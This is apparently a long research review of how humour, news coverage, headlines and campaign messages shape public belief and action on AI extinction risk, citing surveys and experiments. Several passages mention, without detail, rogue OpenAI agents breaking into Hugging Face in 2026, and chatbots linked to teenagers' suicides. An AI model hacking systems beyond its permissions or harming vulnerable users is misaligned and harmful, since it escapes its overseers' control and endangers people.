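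Shared jokes may also help a movement hold together. The humour researcher Massih Zekavat, interviewed for DDRN's *Humor Can Help the Climate Crisis?*, argues that humour can create a community, turn intentions into collective action and let ordinary people criticise the powerful. If making sacrifices for a cause depends on having fellow believers, as it often does in religion, memes might recruit some. Zekavat's argument is not backed by data, and joking can also take the place of action.

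### How far other results apply to AI

The experiments on vaccines, safe sex, climate change and self-driving cars did not cover extinction by AI, so they are only a guide. The finding that jokes make a problem seem less important is the most likely to apply to AI, because it held for advertisements on ten different subjects. The effect could be stronger for AI than for a problem like drunk driving. People already know that drunk drivers kill, but someone unsure whether AI could kill anyone might take a joke as confirmation that it can't.

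The effect on behaviour is harder to apply to AI. The sexual health advertisements asked viewers to look something up, which took a few minutes and was obviously useful to them. Most warnings about AI suggest no such step, so a joke usually has no action to discourage. The idea that humour makes people more willing to campaign has the least support, because it rests largely on a climate experiment whose result failed to replicate.

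The target of the joke probably matters as well. A joke about doomsayers in sandwich boards makes the warning look foolish, while a joke about a company that says its product might kill everyone and then releases a new version makes the company look foolish without making the danger seem less serious. *The Onion*'s video likewise made fun of the conspiracy theory and not of climate change, which may be why it moved sceptics towards concern.

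An experiment could test whether jokes affect public action on AI risk by giving everyone the same warning about extinction, then a joke about the danger, the doomsayers or the companies, or no joke, and then a chance to contact their senator. If 10% would do so without a joke, detecting a fall to 7% would take about 1,350 people in each group. The researchers should also offer the chance again a week later, in case people have forgotten the joke but remember the warning.

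## News coverage and its effect on belief

News coverage could affect how many people believe that AI might end humanity and how high they rank that danger against other problems, and one could change without the other. In 1972 the communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw reported that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, had ranked the issues of the 1968 presidential campaign in much the same order as the amount of news about each. They called the influence of news on these rankings agenda-setting. If this applies to AI, people who have read a few alarming articles may believe that extinction is possible but rank it low, because most of the news they see is about other things.

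### How much of the news is about extinction

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 on news sites in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article could report several kinds of harm, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

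| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, biased systems, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images made without consent, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
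| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk came up in about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3% of the collection. The figure is approximate because about 15% of the model's labels were plainly wrong when the researchers checked them against 1,060 harms they had sorted by hand. They also couldn't collect articles behind paywalls, and they counted a front-page story about extinction the same as a passing mention. The news has changed since 2024. Environmental harm barely featured then, but two years later the power and water that data centres use were a major issue in the midterms.

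Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked more closely at 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. When right-leaning outlets covered the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on abilities that could lead to extinction or loss of control. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about flaws in existing products, such as ChatGPT's easily bypassed safeguards.

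In the ABC poll of October 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. If readers simply absorbed what their news emphasised, the reverse would be true. The articles were at least two years old by the time of the poll, and President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have influenced Republicans more than any news site did.

### Caution, progress and business

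North American news is more negative about AI than news elsewhere, but it is also more negative about most other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two AI models to identify the moral of each story. In North America, the morals were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress and cooperation.

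In a comparison of 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, an estimated 33% of the North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of the others. In the other three regions, 13% to 15% of the articles about AI were negative. The more negative coverage of other subjects in North America may help to explain why AI doesn't stand out when pollsters ask Americans to name the country's biggest problem.

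North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. The adjustment may remove too much, since a warning about AI itself makes an article more negative.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, also found a cautious tone and more coverage of everyday uses and current effects than of speculative futures. Business coverage can be more positive. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found that 47% of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in companies were positive. Articles about companies adopting AI are unlikely to discuss extinction, so growing business use may be reducing the share of AI coverage that deals with catastrophe.

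### Who gets quoted

Many of the people journalists quote about AI work for technology companies. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 British study in which nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Tech Policy Press' *interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry.

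Industry sources don't always reassure readers. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring firm Carma, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025. Sam Altman got 33% of the coverage of AI company leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk the letter asking for a pause. But the American dailies were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Readers therefore hear both warnings and promises from people who sell AI, and may reasonably discount both.

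### Before and after the incidents of 2026

Fear of losing control of AI was in the news long before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Fast and Horvitz's earlier analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which found growing concern about loss of control alongside hope for benefits such as better health care. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* found that, after ChatGPT's release, coverage in Chile grew considerably from 2023 and moved from concern towards optimism.

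The newest count, Carma's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), covers 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 and describes a shift from AI as a productivity tool to AI as "strategic infrastructure". It ends weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Rogue agents must have taken up more of the news after that, if only because there was so much to report, but none of these counts measures the increase.

Most adults told Reuters/Ipsos in September that they had followed the reports about companies wanting to slow down, but stated concern about catastrophe stayed about the same. Agenda-setting theory would predict that AI rose in the public's ranking of important issues over those months even though beliefs stayed the same, but no pollster asked the same ranking question just before and just after the coverage.

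### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether headlines change beliefs. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential risk. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

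Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The last column shows whether each result was still significant after they corrected for this.

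| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| Same | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| Same | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Same | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Same | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
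| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Same | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Same | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |

The existential headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 points in the first experiment is 7% of the scale's range, and the rise on the ten-point scale was only about 3%. Five alarming headlines in a row are more than most readers see in a day, so it isn't surprising that polls barely changed over a summer of such news. Small effects could still add up over years of reading, but that can't be measured in a single sitting.

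Reading about extinction did not consistently make people take immediate harms less seriously. The only evidence that it did is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. The third, larger experiment found a slight rise, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Two studies of this size would seldom differ this much by chance. Half of the people in the second experiment were British, so the headlines may have affected readers differently in the two countries.

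In every group in the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that they were "much more worried" about present risks. But participants rated what AI could or would do, not how worried they were. Someone may think a biased hiring program far more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction.

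People also rated the impact of existential harms, such as a catastrophe for humanity, about the same as that of immediate harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs. This may partly reflect the ten-point scale, which leaves little room for anything worse than mass unemployment, but it also fits Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't think extinction is uniquely bad.

### What the headline experiment leaves open

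The experiment measured opinions straight after one exposure, so it can't show whether the effects lasted or changed what anyone did. The methods section lists a petition for responsible AI development that some participants could sign, but the article gives no result for it. Signing a petition takes little effort, but the result would have been a rare measurement of whether news about extinction leads to any action.

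The design also tests only part of the idea that extinction distracts people from other harms. Someone who reads five articles about extinction has less time to read about algorithmic bias. But if a researcher then asks about algorithmic bias, the question brings it to mind, and the reader may rate it as serious a problem as before. Similarly, during the Covid-19 pandemic people paid less attention to climate change without becoming less concerned about it. To detect lost attention, Hoes and Gilardi would have had to let people choose what to read next, or ask them to name AI's dangers without giving them a list.

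### Pandora's box and pictures of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested words and pictures together in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, using an experiment in the same March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans that asked about science fiction. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read that, according to some people, AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" message). Others read that, according to some people, it will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" message). A third group read both messages and a fourth read neither.

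Participants also saw pictures of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly personal robots, or two film villains, Skynet and Ultron, or saw no pictures. This made 16 groups of about 120 people each. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged the three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

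Support averaged 2.59 after the progress message, 2.41 after the Pandora's box message, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the 0.18 difference between the progress and Pandora's box messages was significant, so it is not clear that either message changed support compared with seeing neither.

The pictures made no significant difference on their own, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read about Pandora's box and saw Skynet and Ultron. Comparing the highest and lowest of 16 small groups exaggerates the effect, since chance alone would typically put them about 0.3 apart. But words and pictures matched best in these two groups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI weren't sure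 what the pictures implied until they read the text.

An editor who puts a picture of the Terminator above an article about AI may therefore strengthen a warning already in the article, but probably won't frighten anyone with the picture alone. The experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning extinction, because the Pandora's box message also mentioned disrupted lives. The experiment also measured support for AI, and people can support a technology they think is dangerous.

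### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics have long worried that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from more pressing issues. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, feared that stories about superintelligence might do this. The argument became much more prominent in 2023, after the open letters. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

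Besides readers' beliefs, the critics' case depends on legislators' limited time and foundations' limited money. A hearing about machines that may exist in ten years does not hold anyone to account for a program that rejects loan applications today. AI companies may gain, because a warning about future systems requires no change to their current products and makes those products sound powerful. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that a focus on extinction reflects the fears of wealthy countries, while poorer ones, such as Kenya, already suffer from misinformation.

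One reply is that a small chance of an enormous disaster can deserve attention even if the disaster is hypothetical. Critics would therefore have to show that the chance is negligible or that nobody can do anything about it. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, objects to commentators who want to dismiss the subject or put it off to the distant future.

Another reply is that the predicted harm to work on AI's present problems hasn't appeared. President Biden's executive order came five months after the statement on extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the safety of powerful models. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit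 that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms.

When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, said he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individual opinions, which the paper studied, from the campaigns that influence policy, and thought the fear of distraction had proved mistaken for both. He added that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, though they were reluctant to cooperate.

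*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but says the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are unsettled. That seems right, since a handful of grants and one executive order can't show what would have happened without the warnings. The midterms are some further evidence against the critics. Extinction was in the news throughout the summer of 2026, and voters still restricted data centres in nearly every local measure.

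News about lost jobs and power bills could also distract people from the risk of extinction, so that they believe in it but seldom think of it. This would matter more for the gap between worry and action than distraction in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read only about immediate harms, but their article focuses on the effects of the existential headlines.

### What AI researchers worry about

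In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI and make the field look more extreme than it is. They think this may alienate the public and discourage people from taking part in decisions. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers and asked what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

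The 3.4% excludes answers about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), which O'Donovan and colleagues put in separate categories. Some people who gave those answers may have had the same catastrophe in mind, so the share could be as high as 12%. The survey's response rate was only 7.6%, and the researchers who answered may differ from those who didn't.

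A question about researchers' top worry also doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust questions that ask for such probabilities, because they treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain the field is. But the two findings are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, just as a voter can think extinction likely and rank it below the price of groceries. Like the public, researchers seem to have a gap between what they think possible and what concerns them most.

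News coverage probably gives existential risk somewhat more space than researchers would. It came up in only 7.2% of the articles that reported a harm from AI, but that is about twice the share of researchers who named it. The comparison is rough, because an article could mention several harms while each researcher had to choose one.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that people in a 2023 survey of the British public chose the same three leading harms as AI researchers: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. This suggests that the debate has not misled the public about which dangers matter. Americans also ranked immediate harms first in polls. The British public and researchers differed more about benefits, with 28% of the public thinking AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. News coverage might explain part of that difference,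 but researchers also have careers in the field and more reason to see its good side.

O'Donovan and colleagues didn't measure alienation, and no poll has asked whether hearing about extinction makes people less willing to take part in decisions about AI. Some Americans seem disengaged from the politics of AI, but Theusch, for one, blamed his inaction on a lack of power and didn't complain that experts were too extreme.

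## Which messages make people say they would act

Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made readers think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. Campaigners need much more than that to get those readers to write to their senator. Several groups have therefore tested which messages people say would move them to act, and a few have counted signatures and letters. Two of the tests below compared extinction with other harms from AI, and extinction came last in both.

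### Ranking 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which of 18 short messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had written three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

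They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), also called best-worst scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. The simplest way to score a message is to take its number of "most compelling" picks, subtract its number of "least compelling" picks, and divide by the number of times it appeared.

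Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once, and choose like this:

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

These made-up scores add up to zero, as scores from this method always do, because each question has one winner and one loser. The method does avoid a problem with ordinary ratings, where people who want to be agreeable can give everything a high mark.

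In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons got a modest score and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. Even among people aged 18 to 24, it ranked fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which participants cared a lot about employment but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. When they talked about children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Jobs ranked first, but may therefore be less likely than the runner-up to lead people to write to a senator.

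### What a ranking can't show

The scores in the made-up table could come from a public in which 52% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 48% after reading about extinction, or from one in which the figures were 5% and 0%. MaxDiff measures which messages people prefer to the others on the list, so it can't show whether any of them works. Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their data when they call existential risk messages ineffective with the general public. Their survey shows only that the other messages were more appealing, and it gave respondents no chance to act.

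The result also depends on which themes were tested. None of the six covered the environment or the cost of electricity, although voters acted on those worries in local ballots a year later.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to about zero. One weak message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in a similar way. Extinction did poorly in most groups, but that doesn't rule this out, because everyone chose from the same three messages.

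The survey also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At that time, there was no recent event to cite in a warning about losing control of AI.

### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues support their ranking with the Google data from August 2021 to September 2025, in which searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. Those searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and the British government's AI safety summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after three deaths made the news: a Belgian man's in April 2023, Setzer's in October 2024 and Raine's in August 2025. The last rise was by far the largest and coincided with the jump in searches for "AI regulation".

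Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that August, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the coverage of Raine's death. If they are right, the rise would support their argument that concern about one harm can spread to others, but the timing alone doesn't prove the link. Google also reports searches relative to the busiest point in a comparison, so the data don't show how many people searched, and frightened people may well search for something other than "AI extinction". The researchers call the data illustrative.

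Low interest does not mean that concern is falling. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls, and Reuters/Ipsos found the same. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed below, says that Seismic found this concern had halved in two years, from 67% to 36%, but the halving probably comes from comparing two different questions.

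### A British trial and a warning about jobs

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, described a "mobilization gap" between passive concern about AI and active participation in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The lab said that hardly any research existed on how to close the gap. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about a harm from AI, and it then measured their willingness to act on an index. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology entrepreneur, reports that environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

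The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the index to the strongest theme. If so, 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the differences before scaling could have been small. Still, extinction was the weakest theme in both the trial and the American ranking, though they used different methods in different countries. The order of the other themes is less certain, since jobs came far behind a theme that Trippenbach and colleagues hadn't included.

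More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is the most useful figure in the trial, but the post gives it only for the whole sample, so readers can't tell whether people who had read about extinction signed less often. Small differences would have been hard to detect anyway. The lab planned to use eight groups. If it did, each had about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 6 percentage points.

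Making the threat to jobs seem more urgent may not help either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a randomised survey from March 2024 in which three groups each read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the latest, which is evidence against the idea that people are calm because the threat seems far off. Americans have become more worried about jobs since then, so the result may not hold today.

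### Starting with the present and adding Hugging Face

Campaigners can use more than one theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script and turned a dial up or down to show their reactions. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation.

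In the first round, in late July 2026, the script's weak point was its argument that AI could lead to catastrophe. It supported this with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face hack. Listeners who might have dismissed the danger as scaremongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified.

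Most participants had not heard of the hack before. That may be one reason stated concern barely moved over the summer of 2026, though focus groups are too small to show how many Americans had missed the news. The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but they don't seem to have taken the warning any less seriously.

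The two rounds differed in several ways, including the participants, so Engagious can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story. It doesn't report testing a script that began with extinction, so the advice to begin with present harms remains a reasonable hunch. Turning a dial is also even easier than signing a petition, so it is probably weaker evidence that someone would act.

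### Campaigns that lead with extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, puts extinction first in its messaging and has prompted more action than the rankings would suggest. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used the group's website tools by January 2026 to send their lawmakers more than 160,000 messages about extinction risk, or about five messages each. At least ten times as many people sent these messages as seem to have joined the rallies of November 2026.

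These are the group's own figures, and nobody knows how many people saw its appeals and ignored them. The group worked with video makers who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. If every letter-writer had come from those audiences, about one subscriber in 670 would have written. Such a low rate is normal for a mass appeal, and without a similar campaign about jobs or power bills to compare it with, we can't say whether a message about extinction gets a lower response.

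ControlAI's success with politicians owes little to its subscribers' emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers won over about 5 to 10 parliamentarians, or at least 1,000 emails for each. ControlAI had more than 110 supporters in Parliament by early 2026, and says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to back its campaign. Politicians in a private meeting have time to hear the whole argument and can propose a law afterwards. ControlAI's record is good evidence that warnings about extinction can persuade legislators, but much weaker evidence that they can mobilise the public.

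The other evidence from groups whose messages lead with extinction is mostly about belief. The Existential Risk Observatory reported in 2023 that articles and videos about extinction by AI made American and Dutch participants more aware of the danger. Wilson, who tested a three-minute explainer on superintelligence in a pilot study, argues that this kind of outreach is highly tractable. In 2023 about two-thirds of Americans thought AI would probably become more intelligent than people, yet most hardly worried about it. Wilson takes this to mean that many of them hadn't thought through the implications.

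The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the bluntest version of the message in September 2025, in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also gave the Harvard talk after which the audience's estimates of the risk rose, though nobody asked the audience to do anything. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he co-wrote, shows that the 20-point rise in the median estimate overstates the change, because the average rose by only 6 points and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after.

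### What gets people to sign

The best measurements of action come from a study that was not about AI risk. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults. Some talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that was trying to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Others talked to a model about something neutral. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

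The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations, but only by £0.08 a person in the first experiment.

The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people. Giving them facts about the issue changed their opinions most but their behaviour least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping them plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. There was no sign that strategies that changed opinions more also got more signatures (correlation 0.18, p = 0.68).

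A comparison of only eight strategies could miss a fairly strong link between opinion and behaviour. The first experiment compared 15 conditions and found a correlation of 0.05, but the true figure could be as high as about 0.5. So the study doesn't prove that opinion and behaviour are unrelated, but it is a good reason not to choose a campaign message by its effect on opinion. MaxDiff may be a somewhat better guide than an opinion question, since Trippenbach and colleagues asked about acting, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether people can predict which message would get them to sign.

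Two of their other results seem more useful for campaigns about AI. First, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had been unconvinced, but raised signing mainly among people who already agreed. Most Americans already want stricter rules on AI, so campaigners may gain more by giving people something to do than by frightening them more. Second, all eight strategies worked about equally well, which suggests that holding people's attention for seven minutes mattered more than the technique. However, the researchers paid participants for their attention, which a campaign usually can't do.

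Appeals to parents' feelings don't always work either, even though children came second in the American ranking. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment on climate change, some parents read a letter that AI had written in the voice of their own child in the future. They were no more willing to support climate policies or donate to an environmental charity than parents who read a factual report.

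### Whether to talk about extinction at all

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with jobs and children because AI has to matter to voters before politicians will defy the industry. When few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it. The rules that parents want after a chatbot harms a child, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, could also help prevent a catastrophe. The researchers accept that a campaign could instead stall at age limits for chatbots.

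*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent to show that one shocking case can lead to a broad law. A coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to the death of the British teenager Molly Russell. Public anger helped to bring about the Act, which gave a regulator broad powers over internet platforms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But the law has stayed on the subject of online harm, and moving from regulating chatbots to banning superintelligence would be a much bigger step than moving from regulating Instagram to regulating chatbots.

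The post also points out that California passed one law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks in the same 2025 session. The first can't have led to the second in any simple way, because legislators had passed a stronger safety bill the year before, which the governor vetoed.

The case for talking about extinction is that it is the danger these campaigners want to prevent. A campaign about jobs may win money for retraining, and one about power bills may move a data centre to the next state, but neither would stop a company from building a system it can't control. Andrea argues that people and countries won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless they understand the danger. Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about water use also risk looking dishonest when someone discovers their real concern.

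80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk* that most people already agree AI is moving too fast but don't treat the issue as important. It advises worried readers to tell friends and colleagues candidly what they fear, because people judge which views are sensible by listening to those they trust. This could work better than an advertisement if people keep quiet because they think nobody else is worried, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

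Talk of extinction also has drawbacks. One commenter on the forum post considers the risk "massively overblown" and would not join a movement that was only about extinction, but would join one about the harms AI is already doing. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a more serious drawback. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk online. Transformer suggests that a radicalised person who believes everyone is about to die may see such an attack as the lesser evil. PauseAI, a protest group whose online forum the suspect had used, condemned the attack.

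The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different audiences in mind. The forum post criticises extinction messages but calls ControlAI's work with parliamentarians crucial. The choice of message also depends on which policy a campaign wants. In its first round, Engagious found that people supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to get rules like those. But none of the six would stop companies from building superintelligence, and it is hard to see why concern about electricity bills would lead a voter to support a ban on it.

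The two approaches come closest to meeting on data centres. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no special rules on AI, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails on their AI systems, only 38% did. About a fifth of voters would therefore drop their opposition to a local data centre in exchange for rules on AI. The guardrails included protection against extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs, so the poll can't show which of the two won them over.
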